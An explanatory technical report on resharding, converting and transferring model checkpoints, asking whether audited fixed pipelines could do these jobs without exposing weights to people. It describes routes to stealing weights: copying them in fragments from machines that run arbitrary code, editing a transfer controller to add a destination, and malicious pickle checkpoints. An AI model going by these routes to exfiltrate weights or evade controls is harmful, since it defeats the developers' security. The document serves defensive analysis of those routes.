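# Checkpoint resharding, format conversion and cross-hardware parity testing, and whether fixed pipelines can do them

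## What is in a checkpoint, and which jobs read and rewrite all of it?

Checkpoint resharding, format conversion and cross-hardware parity testing are routine engineering jobs in the development of large AI models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. Resharding changes which machine gets which piece of that copy. Format conversion rewrites the copy so that different software can load it. Parity testing checks that the model computes the same thing on a new kind of chip as it did on the old one. These jobs matter for security because each has to read every number in the model, and a program that can do that on a machine that can also send files out can steal the model.

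### Weights, layers and chips

The numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, so that the model predicts its training text better. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids the whole cost of training. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture and pay for hardware to run it, though RAND thinks a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

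Software keeps weights in tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers. A matrix is a tensor with two dimensions. Tensors belong to layers, the successive steps of the computation. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. In this model, a table turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. That list passes through 32 transformer layers, each with an attention step, which mixes in information from the other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone. A final matrix then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

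Almost all of this is matrix multiplication, and it runs on accelerators, which are chips built for that arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An accelerator can only work quickly on numbers in its own memory. Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on A100 GPUs, now an old design, with 80 GB of memory each. The parameters of a one-trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 2 TB and would fill 25 of these GPUs. Training takes several times more memory, and engineers also want it to finish in a reasonable time, so they use far more GPUs. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes spreading the training of a two-trillion-parameter model over 12,288 GPUs.

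### How engineers divide a model among devices

A model's parallelism layout is the rule for dividing it among devices, and a shard is the piece of a tensor that one device holds. There are four common ways to divide a model.

In data parallelism, every device holds a full copy of the model and the devices split the training text. With four GPUs and 400 documents, each GPU processes 100. The GPUs then combine their gradients, which give the direction each weight should move, and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Plain data parallelism doesn't work for a model that is too big for one device. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, therefore stores only a fraction of every tensor on each device and gathers the rest just before use.

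Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across devices. For example, four devices can each hold 2,000 columns of an 8,000-column matrix and compute a quarter of the output. The devices have to exchange partial results within every layer, so engineers usually use this method only on chips with very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to each device. On four devices, Llama 3.1-8B would have layers 1 to 8 on the first device, 9 to 16 on the second, and so on, with each device passing its output to the next.

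A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Expert parallelism divides these experts among devices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, with each token using four. Eight devices could hold 16 experts each, and each token would be sent to the devices holding its four experts.

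Large runs combine these. Tao and colleagues trained a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs with the layers divided eight ways and the experts divided eight ways, so one full set of experts occupies 64 GPUs and the cluster holds eight sets. If they had divided the experts four ways, nearly every GPU would have held a different collection of numbers, but the model would have been the same.

### FP32 and BF16

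Two floating-point formats, FP32 (32 bits) and BF16 (16 bits), come up constantly. Floating point is a binary form of scientific notation in which some bits (the exponent) set the size of the number and others (the mantissa) hold its digits. According to the format table in TinyGPT's *Memory tradeoffs*, a guide to training on limited memory, both formats have 8 exponent bits, so both cover roughly 10<sup>-38</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup>. FP32 has 23 mantissa bits and BF16 has 7. Both also have an implied leading 1 that isn't stored, so FP32 has 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits, and BF16 has 8, or about two or three decimal digits.

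BF16's eight significant bits are enough for most of the arithmetic in a neural network but too few for accumulating small changes. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. If a weight is 1 and an update adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, so the weight doesn't change even after a thousand such updates. FP32 values in that range are only about 0.00000012 apart, so the same updates accumulate. Training software therefore usually does the heavy multiplication in BF16, which takes half the memory and runs faster, and applies the updates to a master copy of the weights in FP32.

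### What training saves, and how big it is

Large training runs are often interrupted. An NVIDIA blog post on checkpoint compression cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, roughly one every three hours, and gives 15 to 30 minutes as the usual interval between checkpoints. After a crash, the run has to continue from the last checkpoint as if it had not been interrupted, which requires more than the weights.

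Most of the extra bulk comes from the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. The standard choice is Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps two running figures for every weight: the momentum *m*, an average of recent gradients, and the variance *v*, an average of their squares. Leaving out refinements, the update is

*W* ← *W* − *lr* · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where *lr* is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way takes full steps, while one whose gradients jump about takes small ones. Both figures build up over many steps. Sun and colleagues warn that a run which resumes without them can show large spikes or noisy updates.

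The rest of the checkpoint is small. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the checkpointing system of the Chinese company ByteDance, lists the data loader's position (so that the run neither repeats nor skips training text), the random-number generator's state, the step count and the learning-rate schedule. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found 13 GB of 16-bit parameters, 82 GB of FP32 optimizer data and about 40 MB of everything else. The training software had spread the checkpoint across 156 files.

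For a model of one trillion parameters the sum looks like this:

| Item | Format | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used in computation | BF16 | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam momentum | FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam variance | FP32 | 4 | 4 TB |
| Data-loader position, random-number state, counters | mixed | close to 0 | negligible |
| Total | | 14 | about 14 TB |

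Inference, which means running the finished model, needs only the top row. Sun and colleagues report that a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which is consistent with the 14 bytes.

Actual checkpoints vary around this figure. Tao and colleagues store 12 bytes per parameter, leaving out the BF16 weights because rounding the master copy recreates them at loading time. Their 166.7-billion-parameter model came to 1,863 GiB (about 2 TB), within 0.04 GiB of the prediction. The NVIDIA post also gives 12 bytes, or 782 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it counts BF16 weights, both Adam figures and the gradients, with no master copy. Tao and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 kept its Adam figures in BF16, and the newer optimizer Muon keeps one figure per weight where Adam keeps two. Two checkpoints of the same size can therefore have different contents, which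 makes it harder to write one program that reads them all.

### The jobs

Resharding takes a checkpoint saved under one parallelism layout and produces the same checkpoint arranged for another, with no value changed. The people who ask for it are mostly those running the next thing. A training team loses some faulty machines and has to resume on fewer; a fine-tuning team takes over a model from a cluster much bigger than its own; an evaluation job wants to load last night's checkpoint on four GPUs. Wan and colleagues counted these requests on ByteDance's platform over six months and found 1,870 for resuming pre-training, 13,080 for moving between training stages and 19,844 for evaluation. That is about 190 a day, so this is hardly an occasional favour that a trusted engineer could do by hand. (Changing the number of experts or the width of a layer is another matter. Tao and colleagues call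 that model conversion, and it produces a different model.)

Format conversion turns a training checkpoint into files that other software, usually an inference engine, can load. It drops the optimizer data, which reduces the 14 TB to 2 TB or less. It may also rename, reorder and regroup the remaining tensors and change their number format. AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division to checking models moved onto Trainium, gives two typical examples of regrouping. Three attention matrices that are separate in the version for Hugging Face's software library can become one tensor in the Trainium version, while a pair of feed-forward matrices that the library stores together must be split. Teams request conversions when they need to serve the model to users, evaluate it or publish it. Wan and colleagues complain that every training framework has its own file format, which complicates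 both deployment and handovers between training stages.

A parity test reads the whole checkpoint but doesn't produce a new one. It takes the weights, a trusted implementation of the model, the implementation for the new chip and a set of inputs, and measures how far the two implementations' results differ. If they differ too much, the test should also give some indication of where the difference starts. Engineers ask for a parity test when they are porting a model to hardware it has not run on before. In AWS's version, an AI agent runs the test after asking the user for the locations of the reference weights and the compiled model.

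### Whether the work requires access

People whose jobs process every parameter are often given direct access to all of them, because the job seems to require it. Before ByteDance built its new system, its engineers wrote resharding scripts and adapted them whenever a new case came up. Fine-tuning is often done in a similar way. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes an informed guess that 90% of the researchers at leading developers whose work involves fine-tuning do it with scripts that run on machines holding the weights. Anyone who can run arbitrary code on those machines can save a copy of the weights to disk and then try to smuggle it out in fragments.

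RAND argues that most uses of a model do not need flexible read access to the full weights, so interfaces that resist copying can protect them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard aimed at the most capable state attackers, would put every system with direct access to the weights inside a weight enclave. This is an isolated network zone where only tested and signed code runs and a physical limit caps the rate at which data can leave. The standard's examples of work that needs direct access are training, inference, fine-tuning and research on model internals. They don't include resharding, conversion or porting, and it isn't obvious where these jobs belong. A program has to read every weight to do them, but that doesn't mean a person must be free to choose the program. Reviewers could audit and sign a program in advance, then let engineers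 start it but not alter it. How much of this work could such a fixed pipeline do?

Whether a fixed pipeline can do a job probably depends a good deal on whether the job has one exactly right result. Resharding does, since every value must stay identical bit for bit, and a program can check that without showing anyone the weights. Format conversion mostly does too. Renaming and regrouping change no values, and rounding FP32 to BF16 has one correct result once the rounding rule is chosen, though converting to still smaller formats involves more choices. Parity testing doesn't, because different chips round intermediate sums differently. Even a perfect port gives slightly different numbers, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable. When a port fails, someone also has to find out why. AWS's procedure has a separate stage for writing patches to the faulty components, and nobody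 can audit those patches in advance because they haven't been written yet.

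## How is a checkpoint saved on one layout loaded on another?

Before ByteCheckpoint, ByteDance resharded checkpoints with offline scripts. Each script ran as a separate job that downloaded the old checkpoint from storage, rearranged it for the new layout and uploaded the result. The run that needed the new checkpoint couldn't start until the upload finished. Wan and colleagues report that these jobs took an average of 1,870 seconds when resuming pre-training, 650 seconds between training stages and 593 seconds before an evaluation. ByteDance's teams made about 190 resharding requests a day. If each of the 34,794 requests in the six-month count had taken the average time for its kind, the jobs would have run for about 275 days in total.

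Each job also leaves another copy of the checkpoint in storage. For a trillion-parameter model with full optimizer data, that's another 14 TB. The copy fits only the layout that the script produced, so the next team with a different number of GPUs needs its own. (Every extra copy is also something else for a thief to find.)

The scripts were also hard to write. ByteDance's longest had 3,193 lines of Python. Wan and colleagues show the command for a shorter job, which moves a mixture-of-experts checkpoint from 9,600 GPUs to 6,400. An engineer types in the old and new degrees of tensor, data and pipeline parallelism, but the script behind the command has to cover every combination of model part and layout. Tensor parallelism splits some of a layer's matrices by rows and others by columns, and it copies the small normalisation tensors whole. The optimizer data follows different rules. If a new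 attention design changes how a tensor is arranged, somebody has to revise the script. ByteDance had one script for mixture-of-experts models and another for ordinary ones, with version numbers in the file names.

ByteDance wasn't unusual in this. Mishra (2025), in *Towards building flexible efficient and resilient training*, writes that the field generally relies on hand-written offline scripts and manual intervention. If resharding had to work that way, a fixed pipeline would suit it poorly, because reviewers can't approve in advance a script that an engineer rewrites for each new case.

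### Matching old shards to new ones

An ordinary sharded checkpoint is hard to reload on a different layout because each file holds whatever one device had in memory. A file might contain a tensor with three rows and no record that these are the fourth to sixth rows of a 12-row matrix. The basic save function in PyTorch, the library most of these systems build on, doesn't record that information.

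In ByteCheckpoint, each device still writes its shards to its own files, but the program also collects a description of every shard into one global metadata file. The description gives the tensor's full name and the shard's offsets (where it starts in the whole tensor along each dimension) and lengths (how far it extends along each). It also records which file holds the shard, the byte where it begins and its size in bytes. A new set of devices can use this index to find the data it needs in the old files, whatever layout they were saved on.

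Suppose a matrix has 12 rows, numbered 0 to 11, and each row holds 1,000 BF16 numbers, which take up 2,000 bytes. Four devices saved three rows each. A team now wants to load the matrix on three devices, with four rows each.

| New device | Rows it needs | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–3 | rows 0–2 in old shard 0, row 3 in old shard 1 |
| 1 | 4–7 | rows 4–5 in old shard 1, rows 6–7 in old shard 2 |
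| 2 | 8–11 | row 8 in old shard 2, rows 9–11 in old shard 3 |

The program gets these answers by comparing intervals. If an old shard covers rows *a* up to but not including *b*, and a new device needs rows *c* up to but not including *d*, the overlap runs from max(*a*, *c*) up to but not including min(*b*, *d*). There is no overlap if the first number isn't smaller than the second. New device 1 needs rows 4 up to 8. Old shard 1 covers rows 3 up to 6, so the overlap is rows 4 and 5. Row 4 is that shard's second row, so the device skips 2,000 bytes and reads the next 4,000. Old shard 2 covers rows 6 up to 9, and the device reads its first 4,000 bytes. For old shard 0 the rule gives 4 up to 3, so the device reads nothing from it.

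For a tensor with more dimensions, the program makes the same comparison along each one. Changes to pipeline parallelism are easier to handle because whole tensors move between devices and the program can look them up by name.

To load a full model, every device first reads the global metadata file and lists the pieces it needs, with the file and byte range of each. One device, the coordinator, collects the lists. Under data parallelism many devices need the same tensors, so the coordinator divides the reading among them and sends back shorter lists. Each device then reads its share from storage, copies it into GPU memory and sends it to the others over the links between GPUs, which are much faster than storage. The devices wait until all have finished, so that none starts work with a partly loaded model.

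This procedure is often called load-time resharding. It doesn't write a second checkpoint or require anyone to submit a job and wait. More important for security, no step depends on the value of any weight. Planning uses names, positions and sizes, and the rest is copying bytes. An engineer who wants a new layout has to describe it but doesn't have to change the program.

### Shards that aren't rectangles

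Offsets and lengths describe rectangular blocks, but some shards aren't rectangular. ZeRO, a common method for saving memory in data parallelism, lays the optimizer's tensors end to end as one long list of numbers and cuts the list into equal parts, so a cut can fall in the middle of a row.

Wan and colleagues give the example of a tensor with three rows and two columns, cut into two parts of three numbers. The first part has both numbers from row 0 and the first number from row 1. These don't form a single rectangular block, so ByteCheckpoint records them as two blocks, a 1 × 2 block starting at (0, 0) and a 1 × 1 block at (1, 0). It records the second part as a 1 × 1 block at (1, 1) and a 1 × 2 block starting at (2, 0). The index gets a little longer and the loader has more small pieces to find, but the matching rule stays the same.

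The alternative is to reassemble every tensor before saving it, as PyTorch's own checkpointing did in fully sharded training. To do this, the GPUs have to exchange a lot of data while training is paused. For a 13-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, this took 4.12 seconds, compared with 0.21 seconds for ByteCheckpoint's method.

Training data is harder to reshard than the weights. Each data-parallel group has its own buffer of samples that the data loader has read but not yet used. The program can copy these buffers across if the number of groups stays the same, but has to split or merge them if it changes. In text-to-video training, a buffer can reach 20 GB. When Wan and colleagues moved a 70-billion-parameter text model from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800, the weights and optimizer data took 62 seconds to load, while the full checkpoint took 401 seconds. Evaluations, which account for most of the demand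 for resharding, don't need the data loader.

### Universal Checkpointing

*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs et al., 2024) solves the same problem with an intermediate format. The system rebuilds each parameter in full, then divides it for the new layout. The rebuilt version, called an atomic checkpoint, has three FP32 files per parameter, one each for the weight, the Adam momentum and the Adam variance. The files contain nothing about devices or layouts. Storing everything in FP32 loses no information, since every 16-bit value has an exact FP32 equivalent.

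To rebuild a parameter, the program has to know how the old layout treated it. Lian and colleagues define a small set of patterns for this, which works as a simple language for describing layouts:

| Pattern | What the devices held | How the program rebuilds the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | one device held all of it | use it as it is |
| Replicate | several devices held the same copy | keep one copy |
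| Shard | each device held a piece | join the pieces in the right order |
| Partial | several devices updated their copies separately | average the copies |

The last of these is an exception to the rule that resharding moves numbers without changing them. It applies to models whose training lets copies of a parameter take on different values.

The program also has to remove padding. A parameter with 1,024 numbers doesn't divide evenly among three devices, so ZeRO adds two dummy numbers and gives each device 342. On two devices, each should get 512. If the program didn't remove the padding first, each would get 513.

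Putting the pieces in the right order can also be tricky. Many models store the attention step's query, key and value matrices as one tensor, and in newer designs the query part is larger than the other two. Say the tensor has eight query rows, two key rows and two value rows, and two devices each hold half of each part. If the program joins the two pieces end to end, the result is four query rows, a key row and a value row, then the same again. The tensor has the correct shape and numbers, but its rows are in the wrong order, so the model won't work properly. For pieces that aren't consecutive, Lian and colleagues use a special pattern that records the size of each part.

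This example suggests that resharding needs human judgement, because somebody who understands the model has to declare how each tensor was split. A wrong declaration can produce a wrong checkpoint without any error message. But the declaration is a short description of the layout, so engineers could write it without seeing the weights, and the program that uses it could stay fixed. Lian and colleagues say that a layout outside their patterns would need new code, about as much as their harder existing cases. ByteCheckpoint has a similar limit, because it uses a separate planning component for each training framework.

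Universal Checkpointing is included in DeepSpeed, an open-source training library. Users save a checkpoint as usual, convert it to the universal format and resume from the converted copy. This still creates an extra copy, but that copy can be loaded on any later layout. The conversion runs only when the layout changes and does not slow ordinary saving.

The process is also reasonably quick. For a one-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 AMD GPUs, saving took 0.50 minutes, conversion 2.93 and loading 0.69, for a total of 4.12 minutes. For a 176-billion-parameter model on 384 NVIDIA GPUs, the total was 2.83 minutes. Most of the speed comes from dividing the conversion among many machines and processor cores, which made it 14 to 257 times faster than handling the parameters one after another.

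Lian and colleagues also describe a training run that depended on resharding. In July 2022, after nearly three months of training, the team behind BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, lost its allocation of 48 machines and got 24 instead. The team resharded the checkpoint and continued training. According to Lian and colleagues, it would otherwise have had to stop early or start again.

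### PyTorch, Megatron Core and the timings

PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint and Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, are also widely used. Both can reshard at load time, but for fewer layouts. PyTorch Distributed Checkpoint introduced a separate index that records each tensor's full shape and each shard's offsets, and Wan and colleagues built ByteCheckpoint on this idea. Megatron Core has its own distributed checkpointing, which builds on PyTorch's approach.

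Lian and colleagues tested both alongside their own system. PyTorch's could change the number of data-parallel copies and switch to ZeRO, but it failed when they changed the degrees of tensor and pipeline parallelism. Megatron Core's could change the degrees of all three kinds of parallelism but couldn't switch to ZeRO, and it had problems with a mixture-of-experts model. The failures were errors that stopped the run, which is inconvenient but much better than continuing with the wrong numbers loaded.

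Wan and colleagues compared speeds. These are the times to load the weights and optimizer data onto a different number of GPUs:

| Model | GPUs before and after | Existing system | ByteCheckpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, 4 billion parameters | 32 → 64 | PyTorch, 75 s | 16 s |
| Video model, 4 billion parameters | 128 → 64 | PyTorch, 91 s | 14 s |
| Text model, 70 billion parameters | 2,400 → 4,800 | Megatron Core, 126 s | 62 s |
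| Text model, 70 billion parameters | 4,800 → 2,400 | Megatron Core, 65 s | 54 s |

Both comparisons come from people with a competing system, and the versions of PyTorch and Megatron Core they tested are no longer new. All of the systems take a minute or two and don't require writing a script, which matters more here than the differences between them. Wan and colleagues tested their results with unit tests and by checking whether the training loss continued smoothly after the change. Comparing hashes of the tensors would be stricter.

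ByteCheckpoint needed fixes as it was used on larger runs. On a run with 8,960 GPUs, the coordinator sent its messages through NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, which had to open a connection to every GPU. The library sometimes stopped responding or used up the GPUs' memory. Neither problem had appeared in small trials. The engineers moved the messages to different software and arranged the machines in a tree, so that each one exchanges messages with only a few others. One step in the storage system was also handling files one at a time, so they changed it to work in parallel.

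They found faults like these with monitoring tools that record how long each operation takes, how much data it moves, and which device and file are involved, none of which reveals any weights. But the repairs changed the program, so under a fixed pipeline each one would have needed a new review and signature. Even a single review would be a lot of work, because ByteCheckpoint has about 20,000 lines of Python.

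### Weight transfer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, inference engines run the model to generate attempts at tasks, and a separate trainer uses the attempts' scores to update the weights. The engines then have to load the new weights, often after every training step. The trainer usually spreads the model over more GPUs than an engine does, because it also has to hold gradients and optimizer data, and the two may arrange the same tensor differently. So every update involves resharding, and often format conversion.

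A trainer can pass weights to the engines by saving a checkpoint to shared storage, from which the engines reload it. *AcceRL* (2026) gives AReaL, an open-source framework, as an example. This method gets slow when updates are frequent. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports a production workload at Meta in which GPUs stood idle for up to 27% of the total running time because of weight transfers. Several companies have therefore built systems that copy weights directly from the trainer's GPUs to the engines' GPUs.

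*fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the one at Perplexity, the AI search company. When a run starts, a controller program collects the name, shape, number type and sharding of every parameter from all the GPUs. From this it works out which training GPU will send which parameter to which inference GPU, and in what order. This is much the same information as in ByteCheckpoint's index, but the program keeps it in memory and reuses it for the whole run. After each training step, the controller signals the training GPUs, which write the new weights straight into the inference GPUs' memory over the network.

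This method transferred the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds for models of that size. Many gathered all the weights on one training GPU before sending them out, so the whole transfer had to pass through that GPU's network connection.

*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a slower system, in which a training run sends about 260 GB of BF16 weights to six engines on 24 GPUs in total after every step. The network transfer should take about 0.7 seconds, but the measured updates took 15 to 18. Most of that time is spent gathering the shards, renaming the tensors, putting 512 experts back into the order the engine's software requires, and loading the result. The trainer does this one layer at a time so that neither it nor the engines run out of memory.

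All of these systems must match each number on the trainer to its counterpart on the engine. Some developers write the matching rules by hand for each model and each pair of programs. Jiang and colleagues warn that hand-written rules can fail silently when an update to the inference software changes how it loads a model.

WeightBridge avoids such rules. Every training or inference program already has a function that loads a standard checkpoint and arranges the weights in that program's layout. WeightBridge gives this function a dummy checkpoint in which each weight is replaced by its position (0, 1, 2 and so on). If a training GPU ends up with the numbers 4,000 to 7,999, it holds the weights at those positions. WeightBridge does the same on the inference side and compares the results, so a program can find the whole mapping before any real weights are involved. This works for any model, provided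 that the loading function moves numbers without changing them.

The transfer can't be faster than the network allows. Jiang and colleagues give the minimum time as

*T*<sub>min</sub> = max(*M* / *B*<sub>T</sub>, *M*<sub>v</sub> / *B*<sub>v</sub>)

where *M* is the size of the model, *B*<sub>T</sub> is the combined speed at which the trainer's machines can send, *M*<sub>v</sub> is the amount of data that inference machine *v* needs, and *B*<sub>v</sub> is the speed at which it can receive. The slowest machine sets the limit. In one test the model had 30 billion parameters (61 GB), and each inference machine needed all of it and could receive 400 GB per second. The minimum was therefore about 0.15 seconds, and WeightBridge took 0.18. The standard method in Miles, the open-source framework they used for the test, took 3.57 seconds. With a one-trillion-parameter model on 64 machines, WeightBridge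 took about twice the minimum, which works out at roughly three seconds.

An AI agent, Claude Opus 5, connected WeightBridge to Miles for the 30-billion-parameter test in about 25 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for experiments, and the result passed the correctness checks. A second agent tried to speed up Miles without WeightBridge and had reached only 2.51 seconds after 131 minutes. Fitting a general tool to a new framework therefore seems to be a small job that engineers or agents can finish before the run begins, so reviewers could check the code before it handles any weights.

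Another way to save time is to send only the weights that changed since the last update. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that does this, cutting the amount of data by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression. The engine still ends up with exactly the same weights. A 32-fold reduction is possible only if no more than about 3% of the weights changed. This is probably because BF16 is so coarse that most single updates are too small to change the stored value.

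### Whether anyone needs to handle the weights

Once a run has started, software begins each transfer when a training step ends, so nobody has to take part. A run with thousands of steps needs thousands of transfers, too many for a person to approve one by one. The transfers don't need a file either. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends weights from GPU to GPU without putting them in ordinary computer memory or remote storage. During an update, the system also pauses any generation step in progress and clears the engine's stored intermediate results, so that no single step mixes old and new weights. A long attempt with many steps can still span several versions of the weights. The engine's outputs can also differ slightly from the trainer's, because the two do their arithmetic differently. ByteDance also uses a direct transfer system in production, according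 to *TensorHub* (2026).

This is good evidence that resharding can run without human access to the weights, since companies already do it at a scale where human involvement would be impractical. It doesn't show that the weights are safe in these systems, because someone who can edit the controller program could add another destination to the schedule. In Perplexity's design, the training GPUs write directly into the memory of other machines, and the receiving software isn't notified of the transfer. A secure version would have to prevent changes to both the code and the list of permitted destinations.

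Changes of number format are harder to automate this way. WeightBridge requires the trainer and the engine to use the same format, so Jiang and colleagues ran their trillion-parameter model in BF16 on both sides, although its engines would normally use an 8-bit format. Perplexity's system does convert from BF16 to 8 bits during the transfer, which took 88 milliseconds on the GPU that Licker and colleagues measured. The engine then no longer has the same numbers as the trainer, so checking that every number arrived in the right place isn't enough.

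## How does a training checkpoint become an inference file?

An inference engine loads a folder of files in a standard arrangement. *Checkpoint conversion tool*, a guide from the AI chip maker SambaNova, lists the files in the folder for Llama 3.3 70B. Thirty files hold the weights, and an index records which tensor is in which file. `config.json` describes the architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads. The remaining files hold default settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into tokens. The arrangement comes from Hugging Face, which maintains the main software library and website for open models, and most converters read or write it.

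A training checkpoint holds the same weights under different names, split among devices and often in a different order.

### From shards to finished files

A converter first leaves out data that only training needs, such as optimizer data. This is usually easy because training software tends to store that data separately from the weights. *nemo_automodel.components.checkpoint.checkpointing*, the reference for one of NVIDIA's training libraries, describes one folder for the model and another for the optimizer, so a converter doesn't need to open the optimizer folder.

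NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge converts models between Megatron Core and the Hugging Face format. According to NVIDIA's *Megatron Bridge Conversion Technical Details*, it first lists the parameters on all the GPUs and sorts them by name. The GPUs exchange pieces of one tensor at a time, so they all need to work through the list in the same order.

The program then looks up a rule for each name. One rule turns `decoder.layers.0.mlp.linear_fc2.weight` into `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight`, with a wildcard for the layer number so that it covers every layer. Mistakes in names can be hard to notice. According to the Kempner Institute's *Resharding*, a guide to the training framework KempnerForge, a loader that can't find a tensor under the expected name may stop with an error or print a warning and continue with that tensor uninitialised.

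Once Megatron Bridge has a rule for a tensor, it gathers the tensor's shards and joins them. It splits or reorders the result if the rule requires it, writes it out and moves to the next tensor. Only one parameter has to be in memory at a time. Older converters load the whole model on one machine. SambaNova's needed at least 2.5 times the checkpoint's size in memory, or 350 GB for a 140 GB model.

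The converter may also have to change the number type, usually from FP32 to BF16, but it can't always apply one type to the whole model. NVIDIA's training library looks up each tensor's type in the original Hugging Face files, and the code for a particular model can override this to keep sensitive tensors in FP32. Some converters also quantize the weights, storing them in 8 bits or fewer with scaling factors, and somebody has to choose how to compute those factors.

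Finally, the program divides the tensors among files of a chosen size and writes the index. It leaves out some tensors that the loader can calculate, such as the table of frequencies that some models use to encode a token's position. NVIDIA keeps a list of models for which its loader must recalculate these tensors, which would otherwise contain whatever was already in the GPU's memory.

### Inside a safetensors file

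The weight files are usually in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies. The first 8 bytes of a file are a whole number giving the length of the header. The header comes next, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The rest of the file is the raw data, one tensor after another.

Take the matrix from the resharding example, with 12 rows of 1,000 BF16 numbers, and add a list of 1,000 BF16 numbers. The header for a file with these two tensors would be:

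```
{"a":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[12,1000],"data_offsets":[0,24000]},
"b":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[1000],"data_offsets":[24000,26000]}}
```

On a single line this is 130 bytes long. The format allows spaces at the end, so suppose the program pads it to 136.

| Bytes in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | the number 136 |
| 8–143 | the header |
| 144–24,143 | matrix *a*, row by row |
| 24,144–26,143 | list *b* |

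The offsets count from the start of the data, so to read row 4 of the matrix, a program adds 144 to the length of four 2,000-byte rows and starts at byte 8,144. It needs to read only the header and that row. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM on eight GPUs from 10 minutes to 45 seconds.

The format also requires the tensors to fill the data section with no gaps or overlaps. No two tensors may have the same name, and the header can't exceed 100 MB. There are no rules about the tensors' values, so a file full of infinities is valid.

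### Why safetensors replaced pickle

PyTorch's save function uses pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the objects when it loads the file. An instruction can call almost any function, including one that runs a command on the computer.

Checkpoints in pickle format are a serious problem for a fixed pipeline because they can bring in code that reviewers never saw, even if they approved every line of the converter. An attacker who could write to the checkpoint storage could use this to run code without getting anything signed.

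PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, that is supposed to block dangerous instructions. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* notes that PyTorch's documentation described this mode as safe until the researcher Ji'an Zhou found a way to run code through it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw in the same mode that could let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed that one.

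A safetensors file contains no instructions, so the program that reads it can be small. Hugging Face put its library at about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for the library that reads the older HDF5 format. In March 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in a week. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity.

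Trail of Bits found that Hugging Face's library didn't check for extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second model in another format, and two programs could then load different models from the same file. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal this, since both programs would have the same bytes. Trail of Bits demonstrated the problem by publishing its report as a PDF that is also a valid ZIP archive containing examples. Duplicate names could have a similar effect, because some JSON readers keep the first entry and others keep the last. Hugging Face's library rejected duplicates.

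Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings. The library now refuses files with extra data at the end. For duplicate names, Hugging Face only improved the documentation, so another company's reader can still accept them. The tenth finding concerned empty tensors, which the library still allows because PyTorch models sometimes contain them. Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing JSON with a binary header in the long term, but the format still uses JSON.

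EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the audit results allowed EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI to start making safetensors their default format. The format became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

Converting an old pickle file to safetensors still requires opening it. Hugging Face's conversion script loaded the pickle file without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and asking the user to confirm. The security company HiddenLayer has examined the same danger in Hugging Face's online conversion service.

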